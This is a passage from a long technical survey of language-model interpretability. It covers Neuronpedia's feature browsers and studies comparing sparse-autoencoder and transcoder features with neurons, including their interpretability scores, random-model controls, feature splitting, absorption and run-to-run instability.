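The browser had two other views. One showed every feature active on each token of 25 texts, and the other was a map that placed similar features close together. The first view helps readers find features that fill gaps in another feature's coverage. For example, the main Arabic feature missed five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

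### Neuronpedia's turn from neurons to features

Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) says it began in the summer of 2023 and combined OpenAI's data and code with examples from Neuroscope.

It soon became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at the texts that activated a neuron and wrote an explanation, which a language model scored using OpenAI's method. The game collected over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

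That is less impressive than it sounds, because the method often gave high scores to explanations that ignored context, as with the "don't stop" neuron. Each score also cost about $0.24 in the early version. Lin paid for this himself, so he limited how many explanations a player could submit per day.

Researchers who tried the game questioned its use of individual neurons from the start. Neel Nanda warned that many neurons would have several meanings because of superposition. Hoagy Cunningham suggested using directions instead, and he and two colleagues later supplied about 3,000 working dictionary features. Lin found these less polysemantic than neurons but wanted many more of them.

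In early 2024 Lin ended the game and turned Neuronpedia into a research platform, under the direction of Joseph Bloom, who had trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small. Lin says that the game had helped with only part of one research question, and that he wanted to help more researchers with a wider range of interests.

Sparse autoencoders produce so many features that making, storing and describing their pages becomes an engineering problem. Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small had about 300,000 features, and scoring one explanation for each would have cost about $72,000, at $0.24 per explanation. Lin and Bloom wanted to take over this work so that researchers would not each have to build their own tools.

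These reasons show what researchers needed in 2024, but are weak evidence that features were better units. Lin and Bloom were only "cautiously optimistic" about sparse autoencoders, and hoped the platform would help reveal whether the method was poor.

#### Neuronpedia's feature pages

Neuronpedia's site guide, *SAE Features*, calls the layout of most pages "Anthropic-style". A page shows examples, output tokens and a box for testing new text. It also lists correlated neurons and often has a description written by a language model. Users can vote on descriptions, add their own, comment, and collect features in lists.

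Readers can also search for the features most active on a given text, or search the descriptions by meaning. These searches give readers a place to start, which Neuroscope lacked.

The platform added steering as well, which means changing a unit's activation while the model writes. The usual method adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activation vector:

new vector = old vector + strength × direction

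Bricken and colleagues had run a similar experiment, fixing their Arabic feature at its highest observed activation and letting the model continue a list of numbers. Neuronpedia let people without their own hardware run such experiments, and other programs have been able to use its functions since March 2024.

The new pages drew their examples from less text than Neuroscope's did. Neuronpedia took the examples for one feature of Google's Gemma 2 27B from 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, compared with up to 9 billion for Neuroscope. A feature that fires on one token in a million would have about three examples in Neuronpedia's sample.

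#### Open-sourcing and growth

Lin released Neuronpedia's code and data on 31 March 2025. Until then, his team had built the tools for each new research project, which limited how many projects it could support. The release let researchers write the technical parts themselves or run a private copy with their own models and dictionaries. The public data then covered 11 models and included more than 60 million features and other concepts, with over 50 million explanations.

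The site's current search covers fewer units, 50 million, but the site may hold others that the search leaves out. By late 2026 the site had also expanded beyond neurons and dictionary features, with pages for more than 36,000 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) in 37 models.

### Browsers for large models

In May 2024 Anthropic released a browser for features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model much larger than its one-layer transformer. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features. Outside readers could look at the examples but could not run new text through the model, because Anthropic had not released it. Google's Gemma Scope, released later that year, covered the open Gemma 2 models, so Neuronpedia could also offer live testing and steering. One of Gemma Scope's smaller dictionaries, for the output of one MLP block in Gemma 2 9B, has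 16,384 features on Neuronpedia. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 and includes a transcoder with about 262,000 features for one layer of the 27-billion-parameter model. For the newer Gemma 4 models, Neuronpedia hosts sparse autoencoders by the researcher David Chanin.

With so many features, readers depend heavily on automatic descriptions, which vary in quality. Two language models generated descriptions of the same Gemma 2 27B feature. One description was "mp, mp4, mp3", and the other was that the feature responds to tokens beginning with "mp". These broadly agree, but the second is more general, and a reader could test it by typing in other words that start with those letters.

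A description of one feature in the Gemma 3 27B transcoder was much less useful. Neuronpedia had given a language model the tokens that most activated the feature, the text around them and the output tokens the feature promoted. The published description began with the model's notes on the task, including the line "Let's look for commonalities".

Lists of output tokens can also be harder to interpret in large models. In Anthropic's one-layer transformer, the MLP block's output goes almost directly to the logits, so the list captures most of a feature's effect. The "mp" feature is in layer 10 of a deep model, and later layers can use or change its contribution before it reaches the output. The tokens that the feature lowered most included "That", "They", and Polish and Russian words for "because" and "therefore", none of which is obviously connected to "mp3".

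### The return of neuron pages

Neuronpedia began building better pages for neurons in April 2026. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presented the platform's browser for a small OpenAI model that writes Python code. OpenAI trained the model with most of its weights at zero, so each neuron has few connections, which readers can follow from one neuron to another.

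Neurons in this model can carry meaning in both positive and negative activations, so their pages show a list of each, side by side, with separate descriptions. One neuron activated most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on "sorted", a function that puts items in order.

Lin and colleagues also had to change how they produced the descriptions and examples. The existing method gave labels such as "snippets of code", which are useless for a model that processes only code. A version adapted for Python gave more specific ones, such as "for loop and its iterable". Many top examples were uninterpretable at first because the sample code contained comments and names that the model had never seen in training. Simplifying the code made the pages clearer. The neurons stayed the same, so these improvements came entirely from the pages. The team warned that it had not fully validated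 the work.

Neuronpedia returned to neurons more widely on 9 November 2026, when its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced that the site had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and mentioned 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation described a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have none.

The announcement's headline doesn't explain why Neuronpedia brought neurons back. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* may have prompted the change, since it had renewed the case for neurons earlier that year. The same announcement introduced *ICA Lens*, a tool for finding meaningful directions in a model's activations without training another dictionary. Neuronpedia was therefore adding both neurons and other alternatives to dictionary features, while still hosting the features.

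### Better pages or better units?

Better pages arrived at about the same time as dictionary features, but most of the new tools didn't depend on those features. Researchers had used them on neurons too, sometimes years earlier.

| Tool | Example with neurons |
|---|---|
| Examples from several activation ranges | OpenAI's data for GPT-2 neurons |
| Testing on new text | Nanda's interactive version of Neuroscope |
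| Output tokens that a unit promotes | The "again" neuron in GLUScope |
| Turning a unit off | Gurnee and colleagues' test of French neurons |
| Forcing a unit to be active | The "finance" neuron in CLIP |

An old Neuroscope page and a Neuronpedia feature page differ in both the unit they show and the design of the page. The feature may be easier to understand because it has one meaning, or because its page has more varied examples and a box for testing guesses. A fair comparison gives both units the same kind of page. Bricken and colleagues did this for their one-layer model by publishing neuron pages next to the feature pages and inviting readers to compare random samples. In their own ratings, features were still easier to understand than neurons.

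In the Arabic case, examples from the whole activation range would show that the closest neuron responds to many non-English languages, so readers would be less likely to give it a misleadingly narrow label. But readers still would not find a page for Arabic script, because the model represents it with a combination of neurons. Steering and testing tools could work with that combination if someone supplied it, but the sparse autoencoder found it without anyone having to look for Arabic script.

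## Are dictionary features easier to understand than neurons?

In the direct comparisons published in 2023 and 2024, dictionary features were easier to understand than neurons. A person who rated both without knowing which was which could interpret the typical feature but not the typical neuron, and language models also described features more accurately. However, features are usually active on far fewer tokens than neurons, which can make them easier to describe regardless of what they represent. Few of the tests accounted for this. A high interpretability score also doesn't show that the model uses a feature, because dictionaries trained on models with random weights can score about as well.

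### Human ratings

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any automated measure of how understandable a unit is. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated neurons and features from their one-layer transformer without knowing which were which. He formed a single interpretation of each unit from examples across its range of activations and from the output tokens it promoted. He then gave up to

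- 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation
- 5 points for how well the most active tokens fitted it
- 3 points for how well the promoted output tokens fitted it
- 3 points for how specific it was.

An extra point was available only if some output tokens did not fit, so a flawless unit would score 14.

Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 units. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

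The gap is very large, but it is based on one person's judgment, and he had also helped write the rubric. He may sometimes have recognised neurons despite the blinding, because they are usually active on more tokens than features are. The team also left out 460 of the 4,096 features (11%) because they never or almost never fired.

Asking for one interpretation per unit also puts polysemantic neurons at a disadvantage. A neuron with three clear but unrelated meanings could score almost as badly as one with no visible pattern, even though a reader could describe it by listing all three. The ratings therefore measure whether a unit has a single meaning as well as whether people can understand it.

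More recent work with human participants has addressed other questions. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) described features in a structured language instead of ordinary prose, and found in user studies that these descriptions helped people build accurate ideas of what features do. This can help browser designers choose how to describe a unit, but it does not show whether neurons or features are easier to describe.

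### Predicting activations and outputs

Bricken and colleagues also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, describe each unit and then predict its activations from the description, much as GPT-4 had done for GPT-2's neurons. Claude made 540 predictions per unit, one for each token in 60 short texts. Half the texts came from across the unit's range of activations, so a description that fitted only the strongest examples would score lower. Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons.

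In another test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge whether the unit promoted a given output token. Half of the tokens were among those the unit promoted most, and the rest were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. This is stronger evidence about the model than the activation scores, because the autoencoder is not trained on the model's output. If a description based on a feature's input also predicts its effect on the output, the match must come from the model.

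Cunningham and colleagues compared dictionary features with several other kinds of direction in a small Pythia model, using 150 units of each kind. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and GPT-3.5 predicted the activations. The alternatives included random directions and directions found by two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA finds directions whose values are as independent of each other as possible.

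Dictionary features scored far higher than all the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they scored only slightly higher than the other methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that later features may be more complex and easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

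Scores also varied widely between individual features. Among the first five features in one dictionary, the feature for the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while the feature for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, lower than expected for an unrelated description.

The main test used the coordinates of the residual stream, which are not neurons in the sense used here and were no easier to interpret than random directions. When the researchers tested MLP neurons, they still found many features that were more interpretable than the neurons, but they described the results as mixed because so many other features were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score, so the comparison could include every neuron that fired often enough but had to leave out a large part of the dictionary.

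### Detection and fuzzing

Testing a description by predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced methods that use less compute and require predicting only whether a unit is active.

In detection scoring, a language model reads a unit's description and a few short texts, then predicts which texts activate the unit. If the "don't stop" neuron were described as "the word 'stop'", the model would correctly choose "Please don't stop now" but wrongly choose "We met at the bus stop". The score is the share of correct answers. With equal numbers of active and inactive texts, guessing would score about 0.5.

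Fuzzing works at the level of tokens. Each text has some tokens marked, and the language model classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. Fuzzing and detection can give different results. One feature, described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The language model could identify the right verbs when they were marked, but such verbs are so common that the description did not help it pick out the right texts.

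Paulo and colleagues checked the methods against human judgment by having people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 texts. Fuzzing correlated best with the human ratings (0.69). Detection (0.59) did about as well as the older method of predicting activations (0.60).

They then compared dictionary features with neurons in two larger models. They made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 or 256 most active ones at each token. Each description had to distinguish 100 active texts, taken evenly from ten levels of activation, from 100 inactive ones. These are the median scores:

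| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 residual stream features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
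| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Features scored higher than neurons in both models, but the scores overlapped. In Gemma's larger dictionary, a quarter of the features scored 0.67 or less on fuzzing, while a quarter of the top-32 neurons scored 0.70 or more. Someone who opened one feature page and one neuron page could easily find the neuron page clearer.

A unit can have a clear role and still get a low score. One Gemma feature made the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description, so its detection score was only 0.6. Neurons with a clear effect on the output could also score badly for this reason.

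### Transcoders compared with autoencoders

Transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input, also produce dictionary features, and these may be easier to understand than those from sparse autoencoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared the two methods in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They also introduced skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output so that the features don't have to represent that part of the calculation.

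In Pythia 160M, all three kinds of dictionary had 32,768 features, with 32 active at each token:

| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Correlation with predicted activations | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The first two rows are averages for about 500 features of each kind, and the last row is for only 50. Because the dictionaries had the same size and the same number of active features, the transcoders' advantage can't come from their features being active less often. Descriptions of transcoder features also stayed more accurate at weak activations. In Gemma 2 2B, however, skip transcoders led autoencoders by only about 4 points on both fuzzing and detection.

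The study shows that a comparison between neurons and dictionary features depends on which dictionary the researchers choose. It did not score neurons, so it does not show how much better transcoders would score than neurons.

### Does rare activity explain the gap?

The training of a dictionary favours features that are active rarely, and this can raise a unit's score in two ways.

Ignoring weaker activations can hide some of a neuron's meanings. In the earlier example with two neurons, neuron 1 had activations of up to 10 for concept A and up to 7.1 for concept C. If a browser ignored activations below 8, the neuron would seem to respond only to A. Its page would be easier to read and its description would score better, but the neuron would be unchanged and C would still have no page.

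Mistakes in a description are also harder to catch when the feature is rarely active. A random sample may contain no text that shows the description is too broad, as with "year 2000 and 2001". A sample of 100 inactive texts of 32 tokens each has about a 73% chance of not containing a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest testing descriptions on texts that activate similar features.

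If a unit is active on 20% of tokens and its activity is spread evenly, more than 99.9% of 32-token texts will contain at least one active token. That would leave hardly any inactive texts to test it on, so detection scoring is poorly suited to neurons that are active this often.

#### Which studies adjusted for it?

Bricken and colleagues did not match neurons and features for sparsity. This difference affects their test on output tokens less, because a rarely active unit has no obvious advantage in promoting tokens that match its description. Sparsity might still help indirectly, since a rarely active unit could get a more precise description.

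Cunningham and colleagues adjusted for sparsity when comparing dictionary features with PCA and ICA directions, but not with neurons. A PCA direction can be active on half of all possible inputs, whereas a dictionary feature needs a stronger signal before it fires. They therefore limited the number of PCA or ICA directions active at each token to the average number of active features in a dictionary. The difference in sparsity explained no more than a small fraction of the dictionary's advantage.

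The best evidence on neurons comes from Paulo and colleagues' comparison in Gemma. Each of its MLP blocks has 14,336 neurons, so if 32 count as active per token, the average neuron is active on about 0.22% of tokens. The dictionaries of 16,000 features averaged 32 to 73 active features per token, depending on the layer, so the average feature was active on about 0.20% to 0.45% of tokens. The neurons were therefore about as sparse as the features, or even slightly sparser, but the features still scored 11 points higher on both measures.

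Making neurons sparser by going from 256 active neurons to 32 raised Gemma's scores by only 2 to 3 points and Llama's by at most 1. These figures don't show how much it helped to go from unfiltered neurons to the top 256.

Paulo and colleagues also scored an untrained TopK autoencoder, which allows only a few features to be active at once but has random weights and so has not learned any useful directions. It scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to the 0.51 for random descriptions. Rare activation alone was therefore not enough to make a unit easy to describe.

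Rare activity probably explains some of the gap between features and unfiltered neurons, but these results suggest it doesn't explain most of it. The filter was crude, though, because it ranked all the neurons in a layer against each other, so a neuron could lose a meaningful activation if 32 others were stronger at that token. A separate threshold for each neuron might make neurons look easier to understand.

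### Readable features in random models

A dictionary feature can be easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Some of these versions kept the trained model's word vectors, while others were entirely random.

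The study scored 100 features from each dictionary using fuzzing and reported the results as AUROC, which measures how well the scorer separates correctly marked texts from incorrectly marked ones. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

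As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model on noise, replacing each word's vector with new random numbers every time the word appeared. Scores fell to about chance. The scoring method therefore does not give high scores to just any set of features, and the random models must have preserved something real about the text.

One explanation is that the text itself has a sparse structure. Suppose a word's vector is the sum of a few concept directions, so that

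*x* = *Dz*

where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* lists the concepts' strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying *x* by a matrix of random weights *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The random weights change the directions but not *z*, so the same few concepts are active. An autoencoder could find those concepts in the output even though the random weights do nothing useful with them. Random networks might also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues found some support for both ideas in small experiments but did not determine which matters more in transformers.

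Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test in 2023 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained a dictionary on it. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone would produce. The two results are compatible, because Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random models when the models were small.

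The features of random models also seem to be simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is each token's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there depended more on meaning and less on particular words. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy is not proof of an abstract concept, however, because the features in the noise control also had high entropy.

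Heap and colleagues' results limit what a reader can infer from a feature's page. A clear page for "file" shows that the word produces a recognisable pattern in the activations. This would also be true of many random models, so the page is weak evidence that the model computes with the feature. Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then chose a title that more clearly faults the metrics.

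In Paulo and colleagues' study, features from an untrained autoencoder scored close to chance, even though the model itself was trained. Another study found that when the autoencoder was trained, features from a large random model scored about as well as features from a trained model. The studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that readability scores depend more on training the autoencoder than on what the model has learned.

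### What the size of the gap depends on

The choice of model made the biggest difference in Paulo and colleagues' tests. Features scored 11 to 15 points higher than the top 32 neurons in Gemma and 24 to 30 points higher in Llama, where the neurons were barely better than chance. Dictionary size mattered less, as Gemma's larger dictionary had eight times as many features but scored only 3 to 4 points higher than the smaller one.

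Showing better examples on feature pages also helped, but less than switching from neurons to dictionary features. When Paulo and colleagues wrote descriptions of Gemma features from examples across the activation range instead of only the strongest ones, the median score rose from 0.73 to 0.77 on fuzzing and from 0.72 to 0.74 on detection. The more varied examples raised the fuzzing score of a feature for buffers from 0.80 to 0.95, because it also fired on words such as "buff" and "Buffy". But they made the pattern harder to see for a feature about food, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.57.

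The gap in interpretability between features and neurons also depends on how much of the activation range a test covers. A test that used only top examples would make neurons look easier to understand than they are, because it would miss many of their other meanings. Features also fitted Jermyn's interpretations less well at weak activations, but their high median score came from intervals across the whole range. A browser that shows only top-activating examples therefore hides some of the features' advantage.

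## Which problems do dictionary features leave or create?

Some dictionary features still have several meanings, and dictionaries leave out part of what the model's activations contain. Dictionary features also have problems that neurons don't. The features a browser lists depend on the dictionary's size and on training's random starting values, and a feature may fail to fire on text that fits its description. In most tests on concepts researchers could already name, simpler methods worked at least as well. The case for dictionary features now rests more on finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

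### Splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one feature often turns into several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting. One of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries had a single feature for base64, a code that represents computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encoded plain text.

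Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features for the letter L in one of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, one that fired on words beginning with a capital L and another that fired on words beginning with a lowercase l. Both were easy to find, and some readers may prefer a separate page for each.

Narrow features are more of a problem when they replace a general one. The sparsity penalty can favour features for combinations, as it may have done with "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. A dictionary with nine features for the combinations of three colours and three shapes can represent a blue square with one active feature, but its browser has no page for "blue".

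Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary size gives a definitive list of features, meaning a unique and complete list whose features can't be broken down further. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction carried information missing from that dictionary, while one that made the reconstruction worse duplicated information already represented there.

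The larger dictionaries contained both kinds of feature. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to "make sure". When that feature was active, the smallest dictionary's error was 22% higher than on other text, compared with 13% for the dictionary that had the feature.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features, to see whether a few simpler directions could rebuild each one. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options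 73% of the time.

These results show that many features have meaningful parts, but not that the features consist entirely of those parts. The simpler directions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the features' directions, so the list may be missing much of what makes the Einstein feature specific to Einstein.

A reader who finds no page for "blue" therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, because a dictionary of another size might include it. The number of pages on a topic also doesn't show how finely the model divides it. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, but they found no sign that the features converge on a final list in the larger dictionaries they tested.

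### Absorption

A general feature can also survive in a larger dictionary but fail to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because a more specific feature fires on those inputs instead. It happens when one concept always comes with another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for words starting with S may not fire on "short" if the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

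Suppose the model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Its activation vector for the word "short" is the sum of the two. An autoencoder can represent this vector in two ways:

| Method | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features fire | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The "short" feature absorbs the other | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

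In the second row, the "short" feature has a direction halfway between the two originals, so it can rebuild the whole vector alone. Both methods give a perfect reconstruction, but absorption has the lower penalty. A design that counts active features would also favour absorption, because it uses one feature instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then changed the data so that one concept appeared only together with another that was five times as common. The feature for the common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases where it should have fired.

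#### An example in Gemma

In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to forms of that word, fired instead. Feature 1085's direction overlapped only a little with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth as much as feature 6510's, but the feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information.

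The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Turning off feature 1085 affected the answer far more than turning off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on first-letter information in feature 1085 that a reader would have expected to find in feature 6510.

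Absorption occurred in every dictionary Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds from Google and some they trained on Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the general feature does not fire at all and a single other feature clearly takes over.

Absorption is hard to spot on a feature's page, because the examples show only where the feature fired. A reader typing in new text would discover the gap in feature 6510 only by happening to try "short". Absorption may explain why some of the features that looked clear in Tian and colleagues' study often failed to fire on similar texts. Chanin and colleagues are especially concerned about using a feature to watch for something like deception, where a gap could matter much more than for spelling.

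#### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced absorption by training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations without help. So did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a term that prevents dead features, the loss is

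loss = Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

where *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "starts with S" but not for "short". Its general feature must fire on "short" to keep the error low, so a later feature can't take over that case without raising the loss.

With an average of 40 active features per token, the results on Gemma 2 2B were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
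|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The method helped with meaning as well as spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, that feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had a feature for "Lily" and kept the general one intact.

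The method made reconstruction slightly worse and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues take the results as a sign that absorption comes from the usual training objective and is not a basic limit of sparse autoencoders. The results support this, although the absorption measurements in Gemma used only first letters.

Automatic descriptions of Matryoshka and BatchTopK features scored about equally well, even though the features' absorption rates differed by a factor of ten. A high score is therefore little evidence that a feature has no gaps.

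### Features that appear in only one training run

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets those weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if the two features' encoder weights and output directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7.

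For one MLP block in Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries had 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia block, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret, although shared features had better descriptions on average. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection. Its closest match in the second dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Any single dictionary is therefore likely to miss concepts that another run would have found.

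#### Which features are stable?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied individual features across 96 dictionaries for GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues compared only output directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match.

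Gerasimov and colleagues found that turning off stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than turning off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but their larger number more than made up for this.

A feature's description also gives some indication of whether the feature is stable. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features but only 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4% and 32%. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions. Someone browsing a dictionary therefore has more reason to be cautious about a feature that seems to detect word fragments or punctuation than about one for a phrase or grammatical role.

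Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features come from areas where the autoencoder has several equally good choices. They tested this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 directions lay in the same two-dimensional plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds reliably recovered the other 80 directions, but each feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The autoencoders found the plane but divided it up differently. The unstable features in GPT-2 also occupied a similar region of activation space in every run, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove that it applies to every unstable feature.

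#### Can training make features more stable?

Longer training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder made more difference. These dictionaries all had 16,384 features and about the same number active per token:

| Type | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
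| ReLU with the original penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most stable dictionary in the table was the worst at reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee stability, because nothing in it forces separate runs to find the same features.

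Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off by collecting features from several dictionaries, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK dictionary. But the method requires training several autoencoders, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

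Stability also provides a check that readability scores do not. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score highly, as in Heap and colleagues' study. A browser that showed how often each feature reappeared could give readers some protection against being misled by such scores.

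### What the dictionary leaves out

A layer's neurons describe its activation vector exactly, but a dictionary only approximates it, and no feature page describes the reconstruction error. In the Gemma 2 2B experiments, this error accounted for 28% of the variation in activations with BatchTopK and 30% with the Matryoshka version.

Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but the gains shrink as dictionaries grow. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, doubling the number of features from 768 to 1,536 cut the average squared error by 18%, whereas doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 cut the error by only 6%. The largest dictionary had 128 times as many features as the smallest but still had 42% as much error.

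Some of the error comes from concepts that the dictionary has not yet learned. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the error as a mixture of

- directions that the dictionary lacks
- a part of the activations that is not a sum of a few directions
- mistakes that the autoencoder itself introduces.

A linear function of the activation vector could predict part of the error. The paper suggests that this works largely because the vector still contains the directions the dictionary has not learned. The function predicted a smaller share of the error for larger dictionaries, which fits this explanation because they have fewer directions left to learn. Adding features should therefore reduce this part of the error, but it would not necessarily remove the mistakes the autoencoder itself introduces.

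The amount of variation a dictionary leaves out doesn't show how much the missing part matters. When Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions from their largest dictionary, the model kept 98% of the predictive benefit that it loses when the activations are set to zero. But an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a rare task. Even if every active feature on a sentence makes sense to a reader, the explanation may lack something the model used.

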